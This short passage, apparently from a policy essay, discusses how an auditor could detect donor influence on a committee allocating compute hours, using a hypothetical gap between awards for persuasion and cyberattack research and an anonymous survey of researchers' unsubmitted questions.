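Suppose researchers requested 2 million hours of a donor's compute for work on persuasion and 2 million for work on cyberattacks, and the committee awarded 100,000 hours for persuasion and 1.5 million for cyberattacks. The persuasion proposals might have been weaker, but the gap would show an auditor which decisions to examine. Suspicion of donor influence would be stronger if a public machine with similar applicants funded the two subjects equally. Totals like these would be easy to collect, and researchers could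 use them to study whether donors influence the choice of topics.

Researchers might not submit questions that they assume the donor would dislike. The committee could look for these questions with an anonymous survey each year, asking researchers what they had decided not to propose and why.
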